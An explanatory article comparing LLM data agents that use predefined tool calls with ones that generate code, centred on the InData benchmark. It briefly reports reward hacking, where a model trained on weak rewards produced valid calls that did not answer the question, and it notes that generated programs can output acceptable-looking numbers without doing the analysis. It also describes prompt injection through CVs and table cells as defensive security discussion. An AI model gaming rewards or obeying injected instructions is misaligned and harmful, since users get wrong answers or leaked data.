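# Tool calls or generated code: security and capability when language models analyse data

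## How a language model analyses data, and what can go wrong

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word from the text so far. People use such models to ask questions about data in plain language, such as which product sold best or how many patients came back within a month. A table is often too long to fit in a model's input, and prediction is an unreliable way to do sums, so most systems use the model to specify computations that ordinary software then runs.

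In direct code generation, the model writes a program, usually in Python or the database language SQL, and a computer runs it on the data. In tool-only analysis, the model makes tool calls and is not allowed to write code that runs. Each tool call is a request to run a single predefined function, such as "take the mean of this column", with stated arguments. Both kinds of system are data agents, meaning systems in which a language model plans an analysis and carries it out through queries, code or tools.

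Code can express almost any analysis, so researchers often use it as an upper-bound baseline, which indicates how well a more restricted method might do at best. But a generated program can also do anything to the data and the machine that its environment permits. Limiting the model to predefined functions gives up some of that freedom for more control.

### One question, two methods

Take a file called `cleaned_global_water_consumption.csv`, which holds figures on water use by country and year. (CSV is a plain-text format for tables.) What is the highest per-capita water use recorded for Japan? Karthikeyan K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *InData*, use this as an easy question in a benchmark of tool-only analysis. A model with permission to write code might answer it like this, using pandas, a Python library for tables:

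```python
import pandas as pd

table = pd.read_csv("cleaned_global_water_consumption.csv")
japan = table[table["Country"] == "Japan"]
print(japan["Per Capita Water Use (Liters per Day)"].max())
```

Before writing code, the model receives the question, the file's name and enough about the table to get the column names right. Karthikeyan K and colleagues supply five sample rows in their code baseline. The code does not open the file until a Python interpreter runs it. It then reads the whole table, keeps the rows for Japan and prints the largest value in one column.

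Whoever builds the system decides where the program runs, which may be on the analyst's laptop or a server beside the database. With OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a hosted service, it runs on a virtual machine at the provider, and any file in the model's input goes there automatically. Systems also differ in whether the model receives the result. In a one-shot set-up, the result can go straight to the user without passing through the model. A code interpreter returns the output to the model, so that it can rewrite a failing program and run it again.

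With the benchmark's predefined functions, the same question takes four calls.

| Tool call | What the function does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| `get_columns` on the file | Reads the column names | The list of names |
| `filter_rows` with "Country", "==", "Japan" | Copies the matching rows into a temporary file | The name of the new file |
| `get_max` on the new file and the water-use column | Finds the largest value | One number |
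| `report_number` with that number | Delivers the answer and ends the run | Nothing more |

To call one of these functions, the model outputs its name and a set of arguments. The surrounding application runs the function and sends the result back to the model as new input. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never receives the function's code, only a description of it and the result. In the cycle described in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the application sends the question with a list of tools, the model replies with a call, the application executes it and returns the output, and the model then either answers or makes another call. Each call therefore requires a round trip between the model and the application.

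Here `filter_rows` returns a file name, so the rows for Japan never enter the model's input, but the maximum does. In this one respect, the model sees more with the tool route than with the four lines of Python, whose answer can bypass the model. In the Python route, though, the model did see sample rows beforehand.

The word "tool" also covers functions that run code the model writes. Anthropic publishes a tool that runs shell commands, the typed instructions that control an operating system, and OpenAI offers Code Interpreter itself as a tool. Calling a function that accepts a whole program as its argument is direct code generation, because the function adds no restriction of its own.

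### Three choices inside "code or tools"

The choice between tool calls and generated code combines three decisions that a designer can make separately: how to connect the steps, what the running program may access, and what returns to the model or leaves the environment.

Code's obvious advantage is in combining steps. Python variables keep a table available from one line to the next, and a loop can repeat the Japan calculation for fifty countries with one extra line. A model limited to single tool calls has to keep track of temporary file names and pick each next function itself. Some designs fall between the two. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that calls predefined tools. Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, describe another design, in which the model fills in a short specification (group by this column, sum that one, sort, keep the top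 five) and a fixed function carries it out. In this design, nothing the model writes runs as code, but the user can ask only for what the function supports.

What a program can access depends much more on the environment it runs in than on the programming language. In *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis*, Al Awad, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) present a system that runs generated Python with only approved libraries, no access to the file system, operating system or network, and limits on time and resources. They accept that some legitimate requests fail as a result, such as those that need an outside service. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents that allows a milder restriction, in which a deployment can attach the data as read-only and send everything the agent produces to a separate folder. Tool calls do not guarantee any of these protections, because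 a predefined function can still delete rows from the only copy of a database.

What a function returns also determines how much data the model sees. Suppose `filter_rows` returned the filtered table instead of a file name. The steps would combine in the same way and the function would access the same file, but every row for Japan would pass to the model and, if the model is hosted externally, to the company that hosts it.

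One system might let a model write any Python, run it on a read-only copy of the data with no network connection, and show the user a single number. Another might allow only tool calls but send whole tables to an outside provider. The second system is worse for privacy at least, although someone judging by the labels would think it safer. The systems and experiments in later sections differ on all three choices, so a comparison of "code" with "tools" often compares several things at once.

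### The security terms

Arbitrary code execution is the ability to make a computer run any program one chooses. Security engineers normally consider a flaw that gives an outsider this ability among the most serious. Direct code generation deliberately gives the model this ability, within the limits set by the environment, and anyone who can steer the model gains it too.

Prompt injection is text in a request, file or table that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. This is indirect prompt injection, because the applicant has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes something that the system later processes.

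The comparison in that title explains why the problem persists. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text, with no such separation, and David C thinks it quite possible that no complete fix will ever exist. The post recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own. It also recommends limiting the model's actions through safeguards that do not themselves rely on a language model.

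In data analysis, the choice of what to return to the model affects security as well as privacy. An instruction hidden in a cell has no effect on a model that never reads the cell, but it can affect the model if the program prints sample rows that include it. Even a column name can contain such an instruction.

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a running program can reach. According to *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a sandbox usually bars a program from the file system or the network. Sandboxes vary widely in kind and strength. Egress means any route by which data can leave an environment, including not only web requests but also exported files and error messages sent back to an outside model.

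The principle of least privilege restricts access to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks" (NIST, *least privilege*). For the Japan question, that would mean permission to read one file, a scratch folder for temporary results, and no network access.

### Mistakes, attacks and the harms they cause

A model can do damage by accident. Al Awad and colleagues mention generated code that overwrites files, exhausts memory or leaks private data. An attacker can cause the same damage deliberately by writing the request or some of the data that the agent will read.

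A more capable model will probably make fewer mistakes, and tests on ordinary questions will expose many of those that remain. But a good record on ordinary questions gives little assurance against an attacker, who looks for the rare input that works and can try again after each failure.

| Harm | Through an honest mistake | Through an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | The program prints some rows as a check, and the printout goes to an outside model | Text in a cell leads the model to send the table elsewhere |
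| Altered data | The program saves the rows for Japan under the original file's name | A request tricks the agent into changing or deleting records |
| Compromised machine | The program installs the wrong software package, which turns out to be malicious | The program collects stored passwords or leaves software behind |
| Wrong answer | The column holds text, so that "98" sorts above "310" | Text in the file makes the model ignore certain rows |
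| Exhausted resources | A query pairs every row with every other row and fills the memory | Someone keeps triggering the costliest queries, blocking other users |

Predefined functions reduce some of these harms more than others. If the functions only read the original file, the model cannot overwrite it. The machine is also much less likely to be compromised, provided the functions are sound. A function that inserts the model's argument into a command and runs the result allows arbitrary code execution again. The model can still give wrong answers, because a correct `get_max` called on the wrong column returns a wrong number with no warning. A query can also still exhaust resources without containing anything forbidden, and *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) counts excessive resource consumption among the risks specific to agents that query databases.

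Karthikeyan K and colleagues add that generated code often lacks proper error handling and logging. This makes all the other harms harder to notice and trace, though it is hardly a harm in itself.

### Local data and an outside model

Many organisations want to use the strongest models, which outside companies host, but hold data that they may not send to those companies. A common compromise is to keep the data on the owner's machine, give the model a description of the table, and have it write a program that runs locally. Sending records or results to an external service discloses them to that service (Dahl, 2026, *A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows*), so this arrangement improves privacy. The protection is only partial, because information still reaches the model by several routes.

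A description of a dataset can disclose actual values from it. Pawlak and colleagues' software condenses a public table of 10,000 reports of aircraft striking wildlife from 1.2 megabytes to about 4 kilobytes of column names, types, value ranges and examples. This description contains no rows of the table, but the upper end of the cost range, $7,043,545, is the cost of an actual strike. In a table of salaries, the same line would disclose the highest salary. The example values are also real, and in a small table the list of categories may contain an entire column. Some systems, including Al Awad and colleagues' and the InData code baseline, add sample rows to the description, which disclose complete records.

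Data can also reach the model through feedback from the code it runs, and this route is probably harder to close. A model repairs its code much better when it receives logs and error messages, but these often contain the values that caused the error. Code interpreters return such output by default. The software of Pawlak and colleagues withholds run-time logs unless the application's developer chooses to pass them on, but it cannot yet remove sensitive values from those logs. Users also expose data when they paste part of it into the question. Local software can catch this by comparing the question with the data before sending the question.

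Tool-only analysis has a similar problem, because intermediate results return to the model. These are often aggregates (figures computed over many records, such as a count or a mean), which look harmless individually but can reveal one person's data when combined. For example, if ten employees earn 50,000 on average, and the nine who are not the director earn 45,000 on average, the director earns 10 × 50,000 − 9 × 45,000 = 95,000. A filter on the final answer would pass both averages. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, argues on similar grounds that protection has to cover the whole run, not only the output.

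The generated program can itself leak data. It has access to the full dataset, so if it can also reach the network, keeping the data on a local machine protects very little. Pawlak and colleagues therefore run programs in a sandbox without direct network access, where any outside call has to pass through a gatekeeper with a list of approved services. Users could in principle read every program before it runs, but Pawlak and colleagues do not expect them to.

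An organisation can avoid disclosing data to an outside provider by hosting the model itself, but it then has to operate the hardware and is limited to models it can host. Dahl proposes a stricter separation that still uses an outside model. The model develops the analysis by making tool calls against an empty database with the same structure as the real one, where it can correct errors as often as necessary. The software then freezes the successful sequence of calls and runs it on the private data without any model, keeping results and errors local.

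The drawback is that the model cannot learn from anything that appears only in the real data. In a demonstration on Dahl's own chess games, the frozen procedure ran without errors but printed stray quotation marks around every move. Dahl had to spot this in the private output and describe it to the model, which could not see that output.

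## The InData benchmark: predefined tools against generated Python

The question about Japan's water use comes from InData, a benchmark that Karthikeyan K and colleagues at Duke University published in November 2025. They asked 15 language models the same questions about the same tables twice, once letting them write Python and once allowing only predefined functions. The strongest model scored almost as well with the functions as with Python on easy questions, but about 24 percentage points lower on hard ones. The experiment's design favoured code in several ways, which probably explains part of that gap.

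### Four risks of running generated code

Karthikeyan K and colleagues see four risks in generated code, even when it runs on the data owner's machine. The code may leak data by calling an outside service, corrupt data through errors, or contain weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Its poor error handling and logging also make failures hard to trace. They propose to stop running generated code and instead give the model a fixed set of vetted functions.

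A sandbox with no network connection and a read-only copy of the data would reduce some of the same risks. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026), a study of generated code for electricity networks, also identifies four threats and recommends running such code in a container or virtual machine, isolated from the rest of the computer, with network access off by default. It also warns that a program can produce an acceptable number without doing the requested analysis, a danger that neither a sandbox nor a fixed tool set removes.

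InData measures how much accuracy models lose when they can analyse data only through tools. It does not compare this restriction with sandboxing generated code, so a reader has to judge separately whether a sandbox would have been enough. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a survey of systems that analyse tables, reports that most of them generate code and fewer call tools.

### Tables, tools and questions

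The benchmark's 114 tables come from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets. Each is a single CSV file of less than a megabyte with at most ten columns. They are very tidy compared with a typical company database.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote the tools' descriptions and code under three main rules set by Karthikeyan K and colleagues. Each tool had to do one simple thing, about as much as a single pandas function. It could read the data file but not change it. If it produced a table, it had to return the name of a temporary file containing the table, as `filter_rows` does, rather than the table itself. The final set has 93 general tools and seven utilities: four for arithmetic, two for reporting an answer and one for giving up.

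The tools also had to handle small mistakes by the model, such as passing a column number as text. When a tool fails, it returns only the first and last 250 characters of the error message, so that less data can leak. Gemini flagged tools that might expose individual records, and the researchers audited those by hand and removed several, including one that returned sample rows and one that returned the sum of each row. But the rule covers only what a single function returns, so combining aggregates can still reveal one person's value.

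Gemini also wrote the questions. For each table, it received the column descriptions, five random rows, the tool definitions and an example question. With each question, it had to supply a sequence of tool calls that would solve it, using up to three calls for Easy, at least four for Medium and at least ten for Hard. These sequences only guided the writing, and the researchers did not use them as the answer key or to confirm that the tools could solve every question.

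To produce the answer key, five models from Google and OpenAI each wrote a Python function for every question, using its text and five sample rows. A question stayed in the benchmark if at least four of the functions returned something and all the returned answers were identical. This filter kept 2,063 of 3,416 questions: 484 Easy, 369 Medium and 1,210 Hard. It kept about 82% of the Easy questions but only 54% of the Hard ones.

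Agreement among five models is decent evidence that an answer is right. But if all five answers rest on the same misreading of a question, the reference answer will be wrong, and a tool run based on the correct reading will be marked wrong. Karthikeyan K and colleagues acknowledge that answers from language models may introduce bias.

### A Hard question in thirteen calls

One of the Hard questions uses the same water file as the Japan question. It first removes every row whose groundwater depletion rate is more than two standard deviations above the overall mean. From the rest, it keeps the 2018 figures for countries whose rainfall that year was below the median. The answer is the 90th percentile of agricultural water use (the value that 90% of the figures fall below) divided by the 10th percentile of industrial water use. In Python this takes a few lines:

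```python
table = pd.read_csv(path)
depletion = table["Groundwater Depletion Rate (%)"]
table = table[depletion <= depletion.mean() + 2 * depletion.std()]
table = table[table["Year"] == 2018]
rain = table["Rainfall Impact (Annual Precipitation in mm)"]
table = table[rain < rain.median()]
answer = (table["Agricultural Water Use (%)"].quantile(0.9)
          / table["Industrial Water Use (%)"].quantile(0.1))
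```

If the file has one row per country and year, the same analysis with single-purpose tools might run as follows. This sequence is a reconstruction, and the steps would also work in other orders.

| Call | Operation | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the column names | List of names |
| 2 | Mean depletion rate, whole file | Number |
| 3 | Standard deviation of the depletion rate, whole file | Number |
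| 4 | Multiply the standard deviation by 2 | Number |
| 5 | Add the mean | The cut-off |
| 6 | Keep rows at or below the cut-off | Name of file A |
| 7 | Keep the 2018 rows of file A | Name of file B |
| 8 | Median rainfall in file B | Number |
| 9 | Keep rows of file B below that median | Name of file C |
| 10 | 90th percentile of agricultural use in file C | Number |
| 11 | 10th percentile of industrial use in file C | Number |
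| 12 | Divide the first percentile by the second | The ratio |
| 13 | Report the ratio | Nothing more |

Each step is easy, but the model has to copy eight numbers from earlier results into later calls and give the name of a temporary file five times. In the Python version, variables store these values. If the model takes the rainfall median from file A instead of file B in call 8, the tool returns an ordinary-looking number, and the run continues to a wrong answer without an error message.

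The wording is also ambiguous about whether the 2018 median refers to the original data or the cleaned data. Both the Python and the table above use the cleaned data. A programmer faces the same choice, so the ambiguity does not favour either method.

In the tool runs, each model received the question, the descriptions of all 100 tools and an instruction to make one call at a time. If a reply contained no call or more than one, the software asked the model to try again, which used up a turn. A run ended when the model reported an answer or gave up, when the conversation exceeded 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), or when the turns ran out. Models had 20 turns for Easy questions, 30 for Medium and 40 for Hard.

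The code baseline was much simpler. The model saw the question and five sample rows and wrote one function, which the software ran once. Any error counted as a wrong answer. In both conditions, a number had to match the answer key after rounding to one decimal place. This is generous for small quantities, since a correlation of 0.58 would be accepted when the correct value was 0.63.

### Accuracy with code and with tools

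The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the 15 models. The gpt-oss models come from OpenAI and the Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone can download both. The number in a name generally gives the model's size in billions of parameters. The last two models had extra training in calling tools.

| Model | Easy, code | Easy, tools | Medium, code | Medium, tools | Hard, code | Hard, tools |
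|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.8 | 97.3 | 98.4 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 69.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.5 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 84.8 | 90.0 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 97.5 | 93.4 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 84.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.5 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2 | 69.8 | 90.5 | 72.4 | 81.7 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.4 | 65.5 | 72.6 | 17.1 | 46.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8b | 55.6 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 22.2 | 42.1 | 9.8 |
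| ToolACE-8B | 90.9 | 40.9 | 78.0 | 3.3 | 56.3 | 2.9 |

On Hard questions, gpt-oss-120b failed 6.0% of the time with code and 30.4% with tools, about five times as often. The gap is 17 percentage points for Qwen3-Next-80B and 35 for Qwen3-8B, so a single figure for how much tools raise the failure rate would mislead.

ToolACE-8B has the largest gap here, at 53 points, despite being trained for tool use. It does well on older tests of tool use, but Karthikeyan K and colleagues point out that those mostly measure whether a model can choose the right function and fill in its arguments; a long chain of calls requires more than that.

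With tools, Qwen3-8B did better on Medium questions than on Easy ones, and Llama-xLAM-2-8b did the same with code. The Medium questions are longer and can hardly have been easier to reason about, so some of these models probably lost points for something other than weak reasoning, such as replying in the wrong format.

### How small errors compound

Suppose an analysis needs *t* calls, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then *p* multiplied by itself *t* times, or *p*^*t*. On Hard questions gpt-oss-120b made about 16 calls on average and got 69.6% right. The value of *p* that fits is the sixteenth root of 0.696, or about 0.978:

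0.978^16 ≈ 0.70

So a success rate of 97.8% per step is low enough to produce the whole drop. To match the 94.0% it achieved with code, the model would need a success rate of about 99.6% per step.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*. The answer is ln(*s*) / ln(*p*). At 97.8% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of finishing about 31 steps. At 99.6%, it has an even chance of finishing about 173. When per-step accuracy is already high, a small improvement makes much longer analyses possible.

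The formula assumes that every call has the same success rate and that the model never recovers from a mistake. InData's results fit neither assumption well. If an Easy question takes four calls, as the Japan question did, the 97.3% score on Easy implies a success rate of about 99.3% per call. Sixteen calls at that rate would give a score of roughly 90% on Hard. The actual score was about 20 points lower, so calls in Hard questions went wrong more often on average.

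One possible reason is that a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The models became less accurate as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation history, later accuracy fell further. This happened to larger models too, but largely not to models that reason at length before answering. The gpt-oss models reason this way, so a simpler explanation for their results may be that the steps themselves were harder.

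However, gpt-oss-120b often recovered from failed calls. Of its 16 calls per Hard question, an average of 1.4 (about 9%) failed visibly, because the tool either returned an error or did not exist. If every such failure had caused the run to fail, fewer than a quarter of the runs would have succeeded. The model evidently repaired most of the visible errors, which suggests that invisible ones, such as taking a median from the wrong file, caused more of the failed runs.

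Mistakes are harder to recover from in other tool-use tasks, where a call can change the environment for every later call. In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took failed runs, moved the agent back and let it try again. They could not rescue 95% of the failures by going back one step, or 76% by going back four. InData's tools never modify the original file, so a model that notices a mistake can return to any earlier temporary file, though this uses up some turns.

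The 97.8% is best read as an average over a run, and it depends heavily on the kind of work. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li et al., 2026) tested agents on tasks that each involved several applications. The best performer, Claude-4.5-Sonnet, completed 38.6% of them, with about 20 turns of tool calls per task. The same arithmetic gives a success rate of only 95.4% per turn.

Karthikeyan K and colleagues also tested a variant called Hard+, which slightly alters the column names in the Hard questions, for example from `patient_age` to "patient age". A model can fix this by looking up the real names, which takes one or two extra calls. At a 97.8% success rate per call, two extra calls should have cut gpt-oss-120b's score from 69.6% to about 66.6%, but it fell to 61.0%. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score fell from 50.7% to 38.4%. They interpret these drops as more evidence that long chains are difficult, but the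 extra calls explain only about a third of the drop for gpt-oss-120b. The models probably also guessed at names instead of checking them.

### No answer or a wrong answer

A wrong number can harm an analyst more than a run that stops without producing a number. InData's accuracy scores don't distinguish between the two, but the records of how the Hard runs ended allow a rough separation. The table gives all figures as percentages of Hard questions.

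| Model | Reported an answer | Gave up | Hit the turn limit | Correct | Reported a wrong answer (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.0 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 69.6 | 6.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.7 | 18.3 | 10.0 | 59.7 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 85.6 | 11.8 | 1.6 | 67.5 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 71.0 | 27.4 | 1.5 | 50.7 | 20.3 |

The last column is the share of runs that reported an answer minus the share that were scored correct. It is a minimum for the share that reported a wrong answer, because a run also counted as correct if it ended without a report but its last tool output matched the answer key.

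The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B differs by only two points, but Qwen3-Next-80B reported a wrong answer on at least 18% of the questions, while the minimum for gpt-oss-120b is about 6%. If few of the runs without a reported answer were marked correct, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers with tools about as often as it failed with Python. Most of the gap between its accuracy with tools and with Python would then come from questions it never finished, and a user would at least know that those were unfinished.

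### A program as a plan

Karthikeyan K and colleagues also gave the models a correct Python solution and five sample rows as hints, but still required them to answer through tool calls. On Hard questions, gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 69.6% to 74.9%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 67.5% to 73.4%. Medium scores rose by about five points for both.

Showing the model a program without running it keeps some of the benefit of code without the main danger. A program that never runs cannot overwrite a file or contact a server. The worst it can do is mislead the model into making the wrong sequence of permitted calls. The sample rows carry a different risk, because they show the model real records and could contain an injected instruction. Because the program and the sample rows were always provided together, the program's separate effect is unknown.

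The gain is also smaller than one might expect, since gpt-oss-120b still failed a quarter of the Hard questions when given a correct program. It seems to have had more trouble carrying out the computation with these tools than deciding what to compute. In real use, the model would have to write the plan itself, and some plans would be wrong. That might matter little for gpt-oss-120b, whose own programs were right 94% of the time, but the experiment did not test the model with its own plans.

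A model can plan in pseudocode, an outline that borrows programming notation but cannot run, instead of writing a complete program. In *PGPO*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained four small models to begin simulated housework and online shopping tasks with such a plan. In 10 of 12 comparisons, these models did better than versions trained with no plan or with a plan in ordinary language. Executable code made a worse plan, apparently because its length made it harder to write. These results only mildly support using pseudocode plans for data analysis, because the tasks were different and the models were older and weaker than InData's best. If the plan were made executable, with the tools as its commands, it would be programmatic tool calling.

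The researchers also tested whether models do better when offered fewer tools, which would suit the principle of least privilege. They took the questions that gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-Next-80B had solved with hints, and offered only the tools used in a successful solution. Small models improved greatly, with the one-billion-parameter xLAM model rising from 11.1% to 42.8% on Easy questions. Most of the larger ones did worse or no better. Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 77.7% to 70.4% on Hard, while gpt-oss-120b barely changed on Hard but lost six points on Easy. A list drawn from one successful run leaves out the tools for checking a result or trying another approach, which capable models apparently use.

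### In what sense code is an upper bound

Karthikeyan K and colleagues call the Python scores an upper-bound baseline. This is right in terms of what the two methods can express. The tools are themselves Python functions, so a program could reproduce any sequence of tool calls, and many programs have no equivalent in tool calls.

A model can still score lower with code than with tools, because it may write a bad program where it would have made good calls. On Easy questions, gpt-oss-20b scored 96.1% with tools and 95.5% with code, a difference of about three questions. Llama-xLAM-2-8b scored 69.4% with tools and 55.6% with code. The code scores are therefore a reference point rather than a strict ceiling, even within this experiment, and several features of the set-up affect how far they are from the tool scores.

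| Feature of the experiment | Effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|
| Questions survived only if several models' code agreed on the answer | Widens it |
| Code runs included five sample rows, and tool runs did not | Widens it |
| The code had one attempt, with no chance to correct an error | Narrows it |
| Some questions may have no solution with these 100 tools | Widens it |
| Tool runs stopped at a turn limit | Widens it |

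The filter on questions probably matters most to anyone applying the numbers elsewhere. It removed nearly half of the Hard questions, all of them ones on which code failed or disagreed. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) reports newer models' results on a different benchmark, where agents may use both database queries and Python. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 52% correctly and GPT-5.5 about 57%. The 94% accuracy for code therefore applies to small, clean tables and questions that code had already solved. On messier questions code would score lower, but tools might too.

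The sample rows seem to have had a limited effect on the best model. Adding them together with a correct program raised gpt-oss-120b's Hard score by 5.3 points, so the rows alone probably account for less than that. The single attempt put code at a disadvantage, because the model could retry a tool call but had no code interpreter with which to repair its program. For gpt-oss-120b, retries could have raised the code score on Hard questions by at most 6.0 points. Weaker models had more room to improve, and retries might have considerably widened the gap between their code and tool scores.

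Missing tools could explain more of the failures. With hints, at least one of the two strongest models solved 85.1% of the Hard questions, and the rest had no confirmed tool-only solution. That figure is a lower bound on the share solvable with the tools. Without hints, gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 79.4% of the questions in that 85.1% (about 818) and 69.6% of all the Hard questions (about 842). If both figures come from the same runs, it solved about two dozen questions outside that group, which raises the share known to be solvable to about 87%. Up to 13% of the Hard questions may still be impossible with these tools. Failing those would not be the model's fault, but the user would still lack an answer.

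gpt-oss-120b gave up or ran out of turns on 24% of the Hard questions. More turns or more persistence could have raised its score to at most 93.6%, almost level with code, and only if all of those runs had ended in correct answers. That will not happen, since some of the questions may be unsolvable and some runs would surely have failed anyway. Still, the experimenters chose the 40-turn limit, and it has nothing to do with security.

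InData may also be biased against the gpt-oss models because they use their own message format, which general-purpose software has to convert. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, notes that gpt-oss-120b has a published score of 62.4% on a software-repair test but scores 26% on a public leaderboard that runs it with generic software. Mavrin reproduced the published results of the smaller gpt-oss-20b by using its native format and the tools from its training. InData used a general-purpose program, vLLM, to extract tool calls. On Hard questions, vLLM found no call in about one gpt-oss-120b turn per question, compared with fewer than one turn per ten questions for the two large Qwen models. Conversion problems could explain the difference, but so could a tendency of the model to write turns without tool calls.

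Together, these biases suggest that gpt-oss-120b's true gap on these questions is smaller than 24 points. Only the lack of retries clearly worked against its code, and that could have lowered the code's score by at most 6 points.

### Security was not tested

InData measures accuracy. Its experiments did not include instructions placed in a table, attempts to extract records through the tools, or a comparison of the damage that the two methods allow. Karthikeyan K and colleagues state that the executed code remains secure and isolated, but they base this on the system's design rather than on a test.

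Read-only functions protect the data and the machine only if they are sound, and a language model wrote nearly all of these functions. The researchers say that people should ideally write and verify such tools, and that generated ones may contain errors and security flaws. Their review concentrated on matching names and on output that exposed individual records, and did not search for ways to misuse the functions' arguments. For example, each analysis tool takes a file name from the model, so it is safe only if the function or the operating system refuses to open files outside the folder for that question.

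Error messages can also leak some data. Each message is limited to 500 characters, but 40 failed calls could return 20,000 characters, which is a noticeable part of a small table. The paper recommends locally hosted models for highly confidential data. The data then stays inside the organisation with either method, so the main reason to prefer tools is the risk of running generated code.

### Newer models and training for long chains

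Nobody seems to have published a rerun of InData on the models of 2026. The nearest comparison is *ASCENT*, by Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues (2026) at the drug company Bayer, which tested agents on questions about patient records. Each question contains a trap, such as blood sugar readings in mixed units, and an agent passes if its reasoning avoids the trap. On records in their original format, a fixed sequence of steps without an agent passed 50% of the questions. Agents passed between 38% and 54% with gpt-oss-120b, and between 72% and 83% with Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

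The model that led InData in 2025 is now far behind on a related task, so current models would probably do better on InData too. But the Bayer agents' 31 tools included one for running SQL that the agents wrote, so they were not limited to predefined operations. When Ziletti and colleagues removed the specialised tools for turning questions into SQL, Sonnet 5 wrote the queries itself and was about as accurate, but it made roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many calls. Their results also support Mavrin's point about software, since gpt-oss-120b passed 53% in one agent framework and 38% in another with the same tools and prompt.

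Training can also help if it rewards the right thing. In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test whose questions need one to six connected tool calls. Without examples, Qwen3-8B solved none of the questions that needed two or more. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and a score steers it towards the better ones. When the score depended only on the format and the final answer, the model reached 94% on questions needing one call, but about 1% on those needing two and 0% on those needing four or more. It almost never got a long chain right by chance, so it had almost no successes to learn from.

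Their own method, TIER, also gives credit when the tool names and arguments are valid and when all the calls run without error. The correct answer is worth half the total score, because with a lower weight the model learned to produce valid calls that did not answer the question. Any route to the answer earns full credit, whereas a score based on similarity to one reference solution penalised valid alternatives, and training with that score failed completely at five and six calls. With TIER, Qwen3-8B reached 90% on six-call questions that used tools it had never seen in training. GPT-5, which had three worked examples but no such training, scored 60% on the same questions.

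A small pilot in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) is consistent with this. Training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on single calls did not carry over well to requests that needed several calls, but training it on the combined requests worked for both. A similar problem may have limited ToolACE-8B's performance on InData.

A score of 90% over six calls corresponds to about 98.3% per call. At that rate, a chain of sixteen calls would succeed about 75% of the time.

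## Programs that call tools: two comparisons with single tool calls

Training can make each step of a long chain more reliable. Programmatic tool calling handles long chains differently, by taking most of the steps out of the conversation. The model writes a program that calls the predefined tools, and each result goes to the program instead of the model.

### How a program calls tools

Suppose an analyst wants to know which of three countries has recorded the highest per-capita water use, and the system offers the functions from the Japan example. The model could write this:

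```python
water_use = "Per Capita Water Use (Liters per Day)"
highest = {}
for country in ["Japan", "India", "Brazil"]:
    rows = filter_rows(path, "Country", "==", country)
    highest[country] = get_max(rows, water_use)
print(max(highest, key=highest.get))
```

The loop makes six tool calls, two per country. The variable `rows` holds the name of each temporary file and `highest` stores the three maximums, so the model doesn't have to copy any of them. The last line compares the maximums and prints one country's name, which is all the model receives. With single calls, the model would need six round trips and then have to compare the numbers itself.

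Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the documentation for a hosted version, describes how such a program runs. The developer marks which tools a program may call. The model writes Python, and Anthropic runs it in a sandboxed container. When the program reaches a tool call, it pauses, and Anthropic's service sends the call to the developer's application. The application runs the function and returns the result, and the program continues. When the program finishes, the model receives what it printed.

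The saving can be large when the tools return a lot of data. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives the example of finding which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budget. With single calls, about 2,000 expense lines enter the model's input, and the model must add them up. A program can fetch the expenses, total them and print the names of the two or three people who overspent, which reduces what the model reads from about 200 kilobytes to one.

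This also helps against prompt injection, because the model does not read the expense descriptions. The privacy benefit depends on where the program runs. In the hosted version, the expense lines stay out of the model's input but still pass through Anthropic's container. Anthropic keeps container data for up to 30 days. An organisation that is not allowed to send records to an outside company would have to run the programs on its own machines, which the documentation also describes.

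### From CodeAct to Code Mode

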